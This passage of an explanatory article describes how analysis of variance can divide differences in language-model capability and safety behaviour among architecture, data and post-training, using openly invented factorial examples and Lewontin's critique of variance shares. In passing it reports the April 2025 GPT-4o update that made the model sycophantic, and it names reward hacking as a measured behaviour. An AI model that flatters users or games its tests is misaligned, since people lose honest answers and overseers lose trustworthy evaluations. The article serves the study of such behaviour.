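# Analysis of variance for attributing AI capabilities and safety behaviour to architecture, data and post-training

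## What goes into a trained model, and what there is to attribute

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, is a statistical method for dividing the variation in a set of measurements among the factors that differed between them. It comes from agricultural research in the 1920s, where the measurements were crop yields and the factors were fertilisers, plant varieties and patches of soil. Language models raise a similar problem. One model may score higher than another on a test, or give harmful answers more often, but the two also differ in their design, the text they learned from and the training that followed. Developers want to know how much each difference contributed so they can decide what to pay for next, and safety researchers want to know so they can find where a bad behaviour came from.

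### The stages of training

A language model is a function that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, documents training in more detail than most developers do.

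The developer first chooses the model's size and its architecture, meaning the layout of the computation. The K2-Horizon models range from 0.9 billion parameters to 375 billion. Four are dense, meaning that every parameter in the main body of the model is used for every token. The other two are mixtures of experts, in which a routing step picks a few blocks of parameters for each token, so the largest model uses only 23 billion of its parameters per token. The developer also chooses the number of layers, their width, and the form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it.

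Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. It starts from random parameters and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text to make the model better at predicting the next token. The K2-Horizon team used web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of this text were synthetic (machine-generated). A developer can vary the proportions of these sources (the data mixture), the total amount of text, the amount used for each update, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on about 22 trillion.

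Many developers then add a phase between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any such phase, which usually involves less text than pretraining, and more specialised text. K2-Horizon's mid-training covered roughly 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. Because the model is still learning to predict the next token, this report treats mid-training as the last part of pretraining. A *base model* is the result of pretraining, including any mid-training.

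Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also use preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. During post-training, a developer can vary the demonstrations, the reward signals and their relative weights, and the order of the steps.

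According to *K2-Horizon*, post-training is also where the team's recipes differ most between model sizes. For the largest model, the team trained five separate experts by reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. For the smallest, the team alternated between reinforcement learning on mathematics and on code, with no final supervised fine-tuning. Anyone comparing the two finished models to learn the effect of size is therefore also comparing two post-training recipes.

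### Runs, factors and responses

Suppose a developer who wants a model to write better code considers putting more code into the data mixture and adding a round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Each of these training choices is a *factor*, and the settings it can take are its *levels*. Here both factors have two levels, old and new. Each combination of levels is a *cell*, so there are four cells. A *run* is one complete training of a model under fixed settings, or one complete pass through a single stage. The *response* is the number the developer measures on each trained model, in this case the percentage of problems solved on a coding test. The scores below are invented.

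| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old data mixture | 40 | 44 |
| New data mixture | 50 | 70 |

Two runs in the same cell will not give quite the same score, because training involves chance. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's randomness, chiefly the initial parameters and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures the effects of these two sources separately in a small 300-million-parameter model, with five runs per arrangement. The response was the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Its standard deviation across runs was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did, so either source alone was enough to produce most of the spread.

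Loss is the easiest response to measure, but it can be misleading. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages, because Wikipedia's next token is easier to predict, but is not necessarily more capable. Developers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, such as MMLU for academic knowledge across 57 subjects, GSM8K for school mathematics problems, and HumanEval for short programs. Responses that bear on safety include the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, the rate at which it flatters users or endorses their mistakes (sycophancy), and the rate at which it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test (reward hacking). The division of credit for one response may not hold for another, since the same change in the data can raise a coding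 score without changing the rate of harmful answers.

### Why most cells hold a single run

Several runs per cell are valuable because the spread inside a cell shows how far chance alone moves the response. With large models, most cells get one run because each run takes so much compute. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, used 276,480 GPU-hours for the main pretraining run of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one hour of one specialised processor.) Its standard small experiment, which trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, took eight processors about a day and a half, or roughly 290 GPU-hours. Repeating the main run with a new seed would have taken as much compute as 900 or more of these small experiments, and would probably have produced a second model about as good as the first.

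The largest developers face the same choice with bigger sums. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The budget could therefore have covered repeats. Developers spend the money on trying different settings, generating synthetic data and training models that they never release, all of which may lead to a better product, while a repeat only measures the noise.

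Researchers do repeat small runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), the largest collection of such repeats for the Pythia family of models, added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, or 45 pretraining runs in all. The biggest of these models has 410 million parameters.

How much a single run can mislead depends on the response being measured. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from a first phase of training on artificial bracket sequences. Limited compute meant one run per configuration, but the researchers then trained two more seeds for one configuration. Across the three seeds, the average gain on downstream benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or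 a gain. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order held fixed, although one benchmark, HellaSwag, stayed fairly stable.

### Three meanings of "due to the data"

The question "how much is due to the data?" can mean at least three things, and the invented scores above yield a different answer for each.

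An attribution question can be about a change, such as how far the score would move if the developer swapped the data mixture and left everything else alone. It would move by 10 points with the old post-training and by 26 with the new. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about whole stages, namely how a model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from one stage had never occurred. Only one of the two outcomes exists for any given model, so the other has to come from a new training run or from an estimate. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the record of the original training, without retraining. Any answer of this kind depends on the alternative being compared, so the result of deleting a stage cannot stand in for the result of giving it different data.

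It can also be a question about a set of models, such as how much of the spread in their scores goes with differences in their data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) measured this kind of share for seeds. It took models from seven pretraining seeds, fine-tuned each with fourteen further seeds, and found that 89.9% of the variance in the outcome went with the pretraining seed. That percentage describes those 98 fine-tuned models. A factor that never varies within a set gets a share of zero, however large its effect. If a company released ten models that all used the new data mixture, the data would account for none of the spread among them, even though going back to the old mixture would lower the score of a model with the new post-training by 26 points.

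Perhaps the most common attribution question is how much each change contributed to a model's improvement over its predecessor. For example, an old model scores 40, and a new one with new data and new post-training scores 70. If the new data is added first, it raises the score by 10 points to 50, and post-training adds the other 20. If the new post-training is added first, it raises the score by 4 points to 44, and the data adds the other 26. The data's contribution is therefore 10 or 26 points depending on the order, and the four scores give no reason to prefer either order.

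Geneticists have had the same argument about genes and environment. The biologist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), compared the two to men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks measures what each contributed. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not measure their contributions. Researchers had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead, but Lewontin objected that they had changed the question without noticing. Each factor's share of the variation depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. The shares also fail to predict what an intervention would do, since a simple change in the environment may still alter a trait whose variation is entirely genetic today. He concluded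 that the simple analysis of variance had no use at all in human genetics. The philosopher Robert Northcott, in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), likewise argues that the method is badly suited to measuring causal efficacy, even across a population, where it can make sense to ask which factor is responsible for more of the variation.

Part of Lewontin's case is weaker for trained models. He wanted to replace variance shares with a table giving the trait for each combination of genes and environment, but he thought such a table impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. A developer can train the same architecture on as many data mixtures as the budget allows, and can publish the score for each combination next to any variance shares computed from them. The shares still depend on the population, because somebody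 has to choose which levels of each factor to include in the experiment.

Lewontin also allowed one exception, when the effects are additive. If the model with both changes had scored 54 instead of 70, the new data would add 10 points under either post-training recipe, whichever change came first. The question about a change and the question about a predecessor would then have the same answer. Each change's share of the spread in scores would still depend on which models were in the set.

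### Changing one thing at a time

Model developers' standard practice is to run ablations, small experiments that each change one component and compare the result with a baseline. Hugging Face's rule is to "change only one variable per ablation", because if several things change and the score improves, nobody will know which one was responsible. A change that helps becomes part of the baseline for the next experiment.

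That is a sensible way to build a model, but it leaves cells empty. A developer who adopts the new data first and then tests the new post-training gets scores of 40, 50 and 70, credits post-training with 20 points, and never learns that it adds only 4 on the old data. Testing the baseline, each change alone and then both together fills all four cells. With ten such choices, though, testing the baseline, each change alone and then all ten together covers only 12 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Hugging Face acknowledges that components often interact and that no team has the time or compute to explore every interaction.

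Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It is hard to say how much of the failure came from the combination. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so it could just as easily have missed a single harmful change, and its account gives no results for models with only some of the changes.

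A difference between models that looks like one factor can be several. The K2-Horizon team trained a dense model of 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 36 billion on the same data. At the end of pretraining, the mixture-of-experts model trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks, while using about one-seventh as many parameters per token. Data can't explain the gap, because both models were trained on the same corpus, though the result comes from that corpus alone. But the models also differ in depth, width, attention design and peak learning rate, so the gap reflects the combined effect of all the differences between them.

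In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), the statistician Ronald Fisher, then working on crop trials at the Rothamsted research station in England, argued for factorial experiments, which test every combination of the factors' levels in one design. Every plot helps measure every factor, so the plots needed to measure one effect measure the others equally well. Testing every combination also shows whether the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

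## Splitting the variance of a factorial experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know why some of its models answer harmful requests more often than others, and suspects three training choices. The architecture is either dense or a mixture of experts. The pretraining data is either unfiltered or filtered to remove documents on subjects such as weapons and hacking. Post-training either rewards helpfulness alone or adds safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Three factors with two levels each make eight cells, and the developer trains two models in every cell, with different seeds. The response variable is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers. The table gives the average of the two models in each cell, using invented numbers.

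| | Unfiltered data, helpfulness-only | Filtered data, helpfulness-only | Unfiltered data, safety training added | Filtered data, safety training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixture of experts | 48 | 24 | 12 | 6 |

In every cell, one model scores 3 points above the cell's average and the other 3 points below. For example, the two dense models with unfiltered data and helpfulness-only post-training score 43 and 37. Filtering halves the average rate, safety training divides it by four, and a mixture of experts raises it by a fifth, whatever the other choices are. ANOVA describes these numbers with sums instead of products.

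### The model equation

Let *i* stand for the architecture, *j* for the data, *k* for the post-training and *l* for the run within a cell. The fixed-effects model for three factors treats each score as a sum:

yᵢⱼₖₗ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + (αγ)ᵢₖ + (βγ)ⱼₖ + (αβγ)ᵢⱼₖ + εᵢⱼₖₗ

Here μ is the overall mean. The terms α, β and γ are the effects of the architecture, the data and the post-training. The bracketed pairs are interactions between two factors, and (αβγ) is the interaction among all three. The last term, ε, is the error, meaning the distance between one run and the true mean of its cell. The effects are "fixed" because the developer chose these particular levels for their own sake. (Seeds, which stand in for all the seeds the developer might have used, sometimes call for random effects instead.)

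Averages and subtraction are enough to estimate every term. The mean of all 16 scores is 20.625. The eight dense models average 18.75 and the eight mixture-of-experts models average 22.5, so subtracting the overall mean gives architecture effects of −1.875 and +1.875. Switching from dense to mixture-of-experts therefore raises the score by 3.75 points on average. Models trained on unfiltered data average 27.5 and those trained on filtered data average 13.75, so the data effects are +6.875 and −6.875. Models with the two kinds of post-training average 33 and 8.25, so the post-training effects are +12.375 and −12.375.

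A two-factor interaction effect is what remains of the average for a combination of two factor levels after subtracting the overall mean and the two main effects. The four models with unfiltered data and helpfulness-only post-training average 44. The overall mean plus the two main effects is 20.625 + 6.875 + 12.375 = 39.875, so the interaction effect is 4.125. The three-factor interaction effect is what remains of a single cell's average after subtracting the overall mean, the three main effects and the three two-factor interaction effects. For the cell that averages 48, only 0.375 remains.

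The equation has more unknowns than the experiment has cells, so it needs extra conditions. *Analysis of Balanced Factorial Designs*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, points out that the data determine the cell means but not the separate effects. For example, adding 5 to both architecture effects and subtracting 5 from μ would leave every predicted score unchanged. The usual remedy is to require each factor's effects to sum to zero, and each interaction to sum to zero over any one of its indices while the others stay fixed. With two levels per factor, each effect is then a single number, added in half of the runs and subtracted in the other half.

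### From effects to sums of squares

The total sum of squares measures the whole spread of the results. It adds up the squared distance of every score from the overall mean, which here comes to 3707.75. Replacing each score with its estimated terms and multiplying out the square produces the squares of the separate terms, plus products of every pair of different terms. In a balanced experiment, with equally many runs in every cell, those products cancel. The architecture effects +1.875 and −1.875 each occur alongside every data effect equally often, for instance, so their products add up to zero. *Three Factor Factorial Designs*, a set of course notes, goes through the algebra and arrives at the result on which the whole method depends:

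SS(total) = SS(A) + SS(B) + SS(C) + SS(AB) + SS(AC) + SS(BC) + SS(ABC) + SS(error)

If one run crashes and leaves its cell with only one score, the cross-products no longer sum to zero, so there is no single natural way to divide the total variation.

For a factor A, the sum of squares is SS(A) = *bcn* Σ αᵢ², where αᵢ is the effect of level *i*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of levels of the other two factors, and *n* is the number of runs per cell. The multiplier *bcn* is the number of runs at each level of A. With two levels per factor and 16 runs, the formula reduces to 16 times the square of the effect. The sum of squares is therefore 16 × 12.375² = 2450.25 for post-training, 16 × 6.875² = 756.25 for data, and 16 × 1.875² = 56.25 for architecture. For the interaction of data and post-training, it is 16 × 4.125² = 272.25. The other three interactions, with effects of 1.125, 0.625 and 0.375,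 have a combined sum of squares of 28.75. Every score lies 3 points from its cell average, so the residual sum of squares is 16 × 3² = 144.

Each sum of squares is proportional to the square of the effect, so large effects account for a disproportionate share of the variance. Post-training changes the rate by 24.75 points on average and data by 13.75, a ratio of 1.8, but the ratio of their sums of squares is 3.2.

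| Term | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | F | η² | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 2450.25 | 1 | 136.1 | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Data | 756.25 | 1 | 42.0 | 20.4% | 19.8% |
| Architecture | 56.25 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Data × post-training | 272.25 | 1 | 15.1 | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Architecture × post-training | 20.25 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Architecture × data | 6.25 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2% | −0.3% |
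| All three together | 2.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% | −0.4% |
| Residual | 144.00 | 8 | | 3.9% | |
| Total | 3707.75 | 15 | | 100% | |

### Degrees of freedom and the F ratio

A sum of squares tends to grow with the number of effects in it, so a fair comparison has to account for that number. The degrees of freedom of a term are the number of its effects that can vary independently. A factor with *a* levels has *a* − 1 degrees of freedom, because its effects must sum to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others. An interaction's degrees of freedom are the product of those of its factors. The error has *abc*(*n* − 1) degrees of freedom, which is 8 here, and the total for all terms, including the error, is one less than the number of runs.

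Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives the mean square. In the invented experiment, every term except the error has one degree of freedom, so the division changes only the error, whose mean square is 144/8 = 18. The division matters more when factors have more than two levels. *Three Factor Factorial Designs* works through an experiment on the strength of paper, with three concentrations of hardwood, three pressures and two cooking times. Concentration and its interaction with pressure have similar sums of squares (7.76 and 6.09), but concentration has two degrees of freedom and the interaction has four, so their mean squares are 3.88 and 1.52.

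The F ratio is a term's mean square divided by the error mean square. If a factor has no effect, both estimate the variance of the noise, so their ratio should be near 1. With 1 and 8 degrees of freedom, F exceeds 5.32 by chance only one time in twenty. Post-training, data and their interaction all pass that threshold easily. Architecture, with an F of 3.1, does not, even though the mixture of experts had the higher average in all four comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for architecture's average effect runs from about −1 to +9 points, so 16 runs are too few to tell whether it is harmless.

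With one run per cell, *abc*(*n* − 1) is zero, so researchers cannot run an F test of this kind or separate noise from the three-factor interaction. They can still test the other terms if they assume that interaction is zero and use its mean square to estimate the noise variance.

### What each assumption is for

The division into sums of squares is arithmetic and holds for any balanced set of numbers, even if no random process produced them. The F test also assumes that the errors are independent, have the same variance in every cell, and are approximately normal. Each assumption matters for a different reason, and a training experiment can violate one without violating the others.

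Two runs count as two pieces of evidence because they are independent. If the developer had saved money by pretraining one model per cell and repeating only the post-training, both models in the cell would share the random variation of a single pretraining run. They would probably resemble each other more than two separately pretrained models would, so the residual would be too small and every F ratio too large.

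Each cell holds only two runs and so gives a very poor estimate of the noise. Pooling the residuals from all eight cells gives a usable estimate, but it assumes that the cells have equal variance. Percentages tend to violate this assumption, because a rate near 5% varies less from run to run than a rate near 50%. If a test consists of 100 independent requests, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 points for a model with a true rate of 5%, and 5 points for one with a true rate of 48%. A pooled estimate would then overstate the noise among safety-trained models and understate it among the others. The invented experiment avoids this problem because every cell has the same spread, which is unlikely in real results.

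Analysis of variance relies on normality only to calculate how often chance produces an F ratio of a given size. The effects, sums of squares and shares of variance don't depend on it. Normality is also hard to check in small experiments. In the paper-strength experiment, which had 36 measurements, four standard tests all rejected normality at the 5% level. But each cell held only two measurements, whose residuals are always equal and opposite, so the 36 residuals were 18 numbers and their negatives. The Texas slides mention rank-based tests, which don't require normality but have somewhat less power to detect real effects.

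### Turning sums of squares into shares

The simplest measure of a term's share of the variance is η² (eta squared), the term's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. By this measure, post-training accounts for 66% of the variance, data for 20%, architecture for 1.5%, the interaction of data and post-training for 7%, the other interactions together for about 1%, and noise for 4%.

Noise can only add to each term's η², because squares can't be negative. If none of the three choices had any effect, each of the seven terms would still receive a fifteenth of the total on average, or 6.7%. Someone who saw only the shares might then report that training choices explained almost half of the variation in harmful answers.

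The measure ω² (omega squared) corrects for this by subtracting the amount that noise alone would be expected to contribute:

ω² = (SS(term) − df(term) × MS(error)) / (SS(total) + MS(error))

For post-training this gives (2450.25 − 18) / (3707.75 + 18), or 65.3%. The correction is small here because the invented results vary little between seeds. It reduces small shares by a larger fraction, and architecture falls from 1.5% to 1.0%. The correction assumes that errors are independent and have equal variance, but not that they are normally distributed. A similar measure, ε² (epsilon squared), has the same numerator but divides by SS(total) alone.

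Two of the interactions now have negative shares. A true share of variance can't be negative, so many researchers report zero instead. Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, simulated a one-factor experiment with four groups, a million times per condition. When the true share was 1% and each group had five observations, 55% of the ω² estimates were negative. Replacing them with zero raised the average estimate to 5.7%. Okada advises reporting the negative number as it stands. This matters most when someone later averages the results of many small experiments, as anyone comparing training studies would want to do.

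Mendes and a co-author simulated one-way and two-way experiments under 3,000 conditions and found that the corrected measures, ω² and ε², were nearly unbiased compared with η². Even so, η² is still used more often. Kroes and Finley (2025), in *Demystifying omega squared*, attribute this partly to a lack of clear guidance on how to calculate ω².

### Shares depend on the levels in the experiment

Correcting for noise does nothing about a larger difficulty, which is that the shares depend on which models the developer decided to train. Suppose the company has adopted safety training for good and wants to analyse only the models that have it. Their cell averages are 10, 5, 12 and 6. The overall mean is 8.25, the data effects are ±2.75, and the architecture effects are ±0.75. Counting each cell once, data has a sum of squares of 30.25 out of 32.75, so it accounts for 92% of the variance between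 cells. In the full experiment, data accounts for 21% of the variance between cells. (That is slightly more than its η² of 20% because the comparison leaves out the noise.)

Filtering halves the rate of harmful answers in both analyses. Data accounts for 92% of the variance between cells among the helpfulness-only models. That share drops to 21% only when the two groups of models are pooled, because the large difference between them adds to the total variance. The claims "data explains 92% of harmful behaviour" and "data explains 21%" could therefore both be correct descriptions of the same filter.

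A large share of the variance isn't strong evidence of an effect, either. Among the eight safety-trained models, the F ratio for data is only 3.4, below the threshold of 7.7 for an experiment of that size. The filter removes 5 or 6 points in these models, which isn't much when seeds vary by 3 points in either direction.

The shares also depend on how far apart the levels of a factor are. If the developer had tried a milder filter that removed a quarter of the harmful answers rather than half, η² for data would have been about 5% instead of 20%. An experimenter can make almost any factor look important by including an extreme version of it, or unimportant by comparing two versions that barely differ.

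### Lewontin's argument, step by step

Fisher already wanted to divide variance among causes before he wrote about factorial experiments. In 1918 he called the square of the standard deviation the "variance" so that he could "ascribe to the constituent causes fractions or percentages of the total variance" (quoted in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*). Geneticists call the genetic fraction of a trait's variance its heritability, which is the same kind of share as η². By the 1970s the psychologist Arthur Jensen was using the high heritability of IQ to argue that genes largely determine intelligence, and Lewontin wrote his 1974 paper against this kind of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes the paper as an informal account of what population geneticists already accepted, written for a wider audience. The biologist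 Lancelot Hogben had made similar points in 1933.

Lewontin's argument starts from single cases. We can sometimes sensibly ask which of two alternative causes produced a result, such as whether a disorder came from a rare gene or from an ordinary mixture of many genes and circumstances. But when causes work together, as when one man mixes mortar and another lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the result each produced. If a mixture-of-experts model answers 48% of harmful requests, we can't attribute some of those percentage points to its architecture and the rest to its data, because without either there would be no model.

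Researchers respond by analysing differences instead. They split an individual's deviation from the population mean into parts for the genotype, the environment, the interaction between them, and error. Lewontin's next premise is that this equation is tautological. It can't be wrong, because the interaction and the error are defined as whatever is left over. Its terms are also all in units of the trait, so they don't measure how much the causes varied. A small environmental term could mean that everyone lived in similar conditions, or that conditions differed greatly but had little effect. Likewise, if data accounts for a small share of the variance in a behaviour, the two data sets may have been nearly identical, or the behaviour may depend little on data.

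The shares depend on the population because the genetic term in the same equation averages over the environments people actually live in, and the environmental term averages over the genotypes they have. Lewontin therefore called the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

Jensen had explained environmental variance as the variation that would be left if all genetic differences disappeared, but Lewontin showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the invented experiment, data accounts for 21% of the variance between cells, but giving every model unfiltered data increases that variance by 26% instead of reducing it by 21%, because the other choices matter more when the rates are high. Giving every model filtered data reduces it by 68%.

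Geneticists call the table that Lewontin wanted in place of variance shares the *norm of reaction*, and draw it as a graph with one curve for each genotype. He reproduced data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the curves crossed, so the hardiest type at one temperature was not the hardiest at another. Lewontin made an exception for additive effects, whose curves are parallel. But he warned against inferring additivity from an analysis that finds little interaction, because an analysis over a narrow range of environments can miss interactions that occur over a wider one.

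### What a randomised experiment can answer

This argument gets some of its force from human data, in which genes and environments don't vary independently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's basketball example, tall, athletic children are more likely to receive coaching, so a naive analysis attributes some of the coaching's effect to their genes. In Lewontin's own example, a gene affects skin colour and employers discriminate by skin colour, so income counts as "heritable".

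A developer who runs a factorial experiment avoids this problem by choosing which data each model gets and training every architecture on every data set equally often. Random seeds and random allocation of runs to machines and dates keep other influences from correlating with the factors. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, treat randomisation as a form of intervention, because the experimenter assigns each subject a treatment regardless of what it would otherwise have received. The differences between cell averages are therefore estimates of causal effects. With the rest of the recipe held fixed, switching from unfiltered to filtered data lowered the rate by 20 points for one combination of the other factors, 5 for another, and 13.75 on average across all four.

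Lu and Bourrat also reply to the charges that heritability is tautological and depends on the population. They argue that it looks empty only to someone who expects it to reveal a mechanism, while its purpose is to find the sources of variation in one population. For that purpose, it is legitimate to ask which existing differences explain the existing variation. A developer can ask the same about its own 16 models, as long as nobody applies the answer to a different set.

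Lu and Bourrat also work out what a share of the variance means causally. In one of their examples, two plant genotypes grow at three temperatures, the effects are additive, and genotype accounts for 60% of the variance in height. Giving every plant the same genotype would reduce the variance by 60%, whichever genotype was chosen, so here the share describes the result of an intervention. In a second example, the effects interact and the genetic share is 50%. Giving every plant the same genotype would now reduce the variance by 34% or 66%, depending on the genotype. The share is the average of these two figures, and Lu and Bourrat doubt that such an average has much practical use.

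The same calculation works for the invented models. Post-training accounts for 69% of the variance between cells. Giving every model safety training would remove 96% of that variance, and giving every model helpfulness-only post-training would remove 41%. The 69% is the average of these two figures, after rounding, but a developer can't apply an average of the two recipes. The separate figures are more useful for choosing a recipe, and the rates themselves are more useful still.

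According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin on human traits, although a few defend causal readings of heritability. They disagree partly about whether interactions are large enough to matter, which is hard to settle in people, but training experiments can measure interactions directly. In this experiment, interactions account for 8% of the total variance, which was enough to make the variance shares a poor guide to what fixing a factor would do.

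*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) raises another objection, which applies even when effects are additive. It imagines plants whose average height is 80, 50 or 20 units with expensive, average or cheap fertiliser, and 55, 50 or 45 with one of three breeds. Fertiliser and breed don't interact, and fertiliser has a sum of squares of 5,400 against 150 for breed. Suppose a farmer who now uses all the fertilisers and breeds equally can afford only one of two improvements. Increasing the proportion of plants that get expensive fertiliser from a third to 40% would add 3 units to the average height. Switching entirely to the best breed would add 5, so the farmer should choose the breed even though it accounts for far less of the variance.

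Northcott instead defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome with a stated alternative, with everything else held fixed. Calculating this difference often takes only two cells of the table used for ANOVA. A developer whose dense models already have safety training would compare 10 with 5 to see what filtering adds. A developer whose dense models have neither would compare 40 with 20 for filtering, and 40 with 10 for safety training. To choose between the two measures, it would also compare their costs, which no share of variance includes.

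A training experiment also doesn't identify the exact cause of an effect. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly distinguish effects from measurable factors, which makes it look too easy to get from differences between varieties and locations to the particular genes and conditions responsible. A developer can trace causes more easily than a geneticist, because the developer wrote the filter and kept a copy of the data. But a filter that removes documents about weapons may also remove much chemistry and military history, and leave less text to train on. The experiment measures the combined effect of these changes, and separating them would require more cells.

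## Interactions: when the effects of training choices do not add

If the effects of training choices simply added up, a developer could measure each change once, on any model, and predict the result of every combination. For the invented experiment with architecture *i*, data *j* and post-training *k*, this additive model is the earlier equation without its interaction terms:

yᵢⱼₖₗ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + εᵢⱼₖₗ

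Testing whether the effects of two changes add requires four cells: neither change, each change alone, and both. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models for all four while studying how to build an Arabic language model from only 200 million tokens of Arabic text. The two changes were making the model larger and mixing English text into its training data. The scores below are percentages on an Arabic translation of ARC Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing earns about 25%.

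| | Arabic text only | Arabic and English text |
|---|---|---|
| 380 million parameters | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| 1.43 billion parameters | 31.1 | 37.4 |

With Arabic text only, the larger model scored 0.7 points higher than the smaller one. Including English text raised the smaller model's score by 0.4 points. If these effects added, the larger model with English text would have scored 31.5, but it scored 37.4. The 5.9-point difference is the interaction, and it is about five times as large as the two separate effects combined. The test may account for some of this, because a model that is close to guessing can learn a good deal before its score rises.

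### Additivity depends on the scale

In the invented experiment, filtering the data lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 or 24 points when post-training rewards only helpfulness, and by 5 or 6 points when it includes safety training. Data and post-training therefore interact when the effect is measured in points. But filtering halves the rate in every comparison, so its effect is constant on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of the rate falls by 0.69 with filtering and by 1.39 with safety training, and rises by 0.18 with a mixture of experts, whatever the other choices are.

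In an analysis of variance on the logarithms of the eight cell averages, post-training accounts for 79% of the variance, data for 20% and architecture for 1%. The interactions account for none, compared with 8% of the variance between cells on the original scale. So whether data and post-training interact depends on the scale the developer uses to measure the response.

The better scale depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate how many harmful answers a filter will prevent, a developer needs the effect in percentage points, which depends on the post-training. Ratios are better for predicting the filter's effect under a new recipe, because the filter halved the rate of harmful answers for every recipe in the experiment.

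Taking logarithms also changes the noise, which was equal in every cell on the original scale. The two dense models with unfiltered data and helpfulness-only post-training scored 43 and 37, a difference of 16%, while the two with filtered data and safety training scored 8 and 2, a fourfold difference. The noise on the log scale is therefore far larger for the safest models, which violates the F test's assumption of equal variance. The log scale also brings some interaction back, because the average of the logarithms of 8 and 2 is the logarithm of 4, while the cell's average is 5. A model that never gave a harmful answer would score zero, which has no logarithm. Statisticians often deal with these problems by using a generalised linear model, which applies the logarithm to each cell's expected rate and models the noise on the original scale.

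The best-known formula for the loss of a language model is additive by construction. DeepMind researchers published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it as

L(N, D) = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Raising N from 1 billion to 10 billion lowers the predicted loss by 0.19, whether the model trains on 20 billion tokens or 200 billion. Anyone who fits this formula has assumed that size and data do not interact, and can't discover otherwise from the fit. The assumption also belongs to one scale. If the response is the reducible loss, meaning the part above 1.69, the same increase in size cuts it by 22% with 20 billion tokens and by 30% with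 200 billion.

The Chinchilla formula describes models that see fresh text throughout training. When text is scarce and developers have to repeat it, researchers have started to fit formulas that treat model size and data jointly. *Mixture pretraining under data constraints*, an anonymous 2026 paper described by Jeha and colleagues, predicts the loss from model size, total compute, the amount of scarce text and its proportion in the mixture. It includes more than 2,000 training runs on models of 101 million to 936 million parameters.

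### Interactions that no change of scale removes

The logarithm stretches some parts of a scale and compresses others, but it never changes which of two models scored higher. Nor does any other transformation that preserves order, so a change that helps one model and harms another does so on all of these scales.

Jeha and colleagues found such a reversal when they trained models on Arabic text alone, repeating the text up to 100 times. The response variable was loss on held-out Arabic text, so lower is better.

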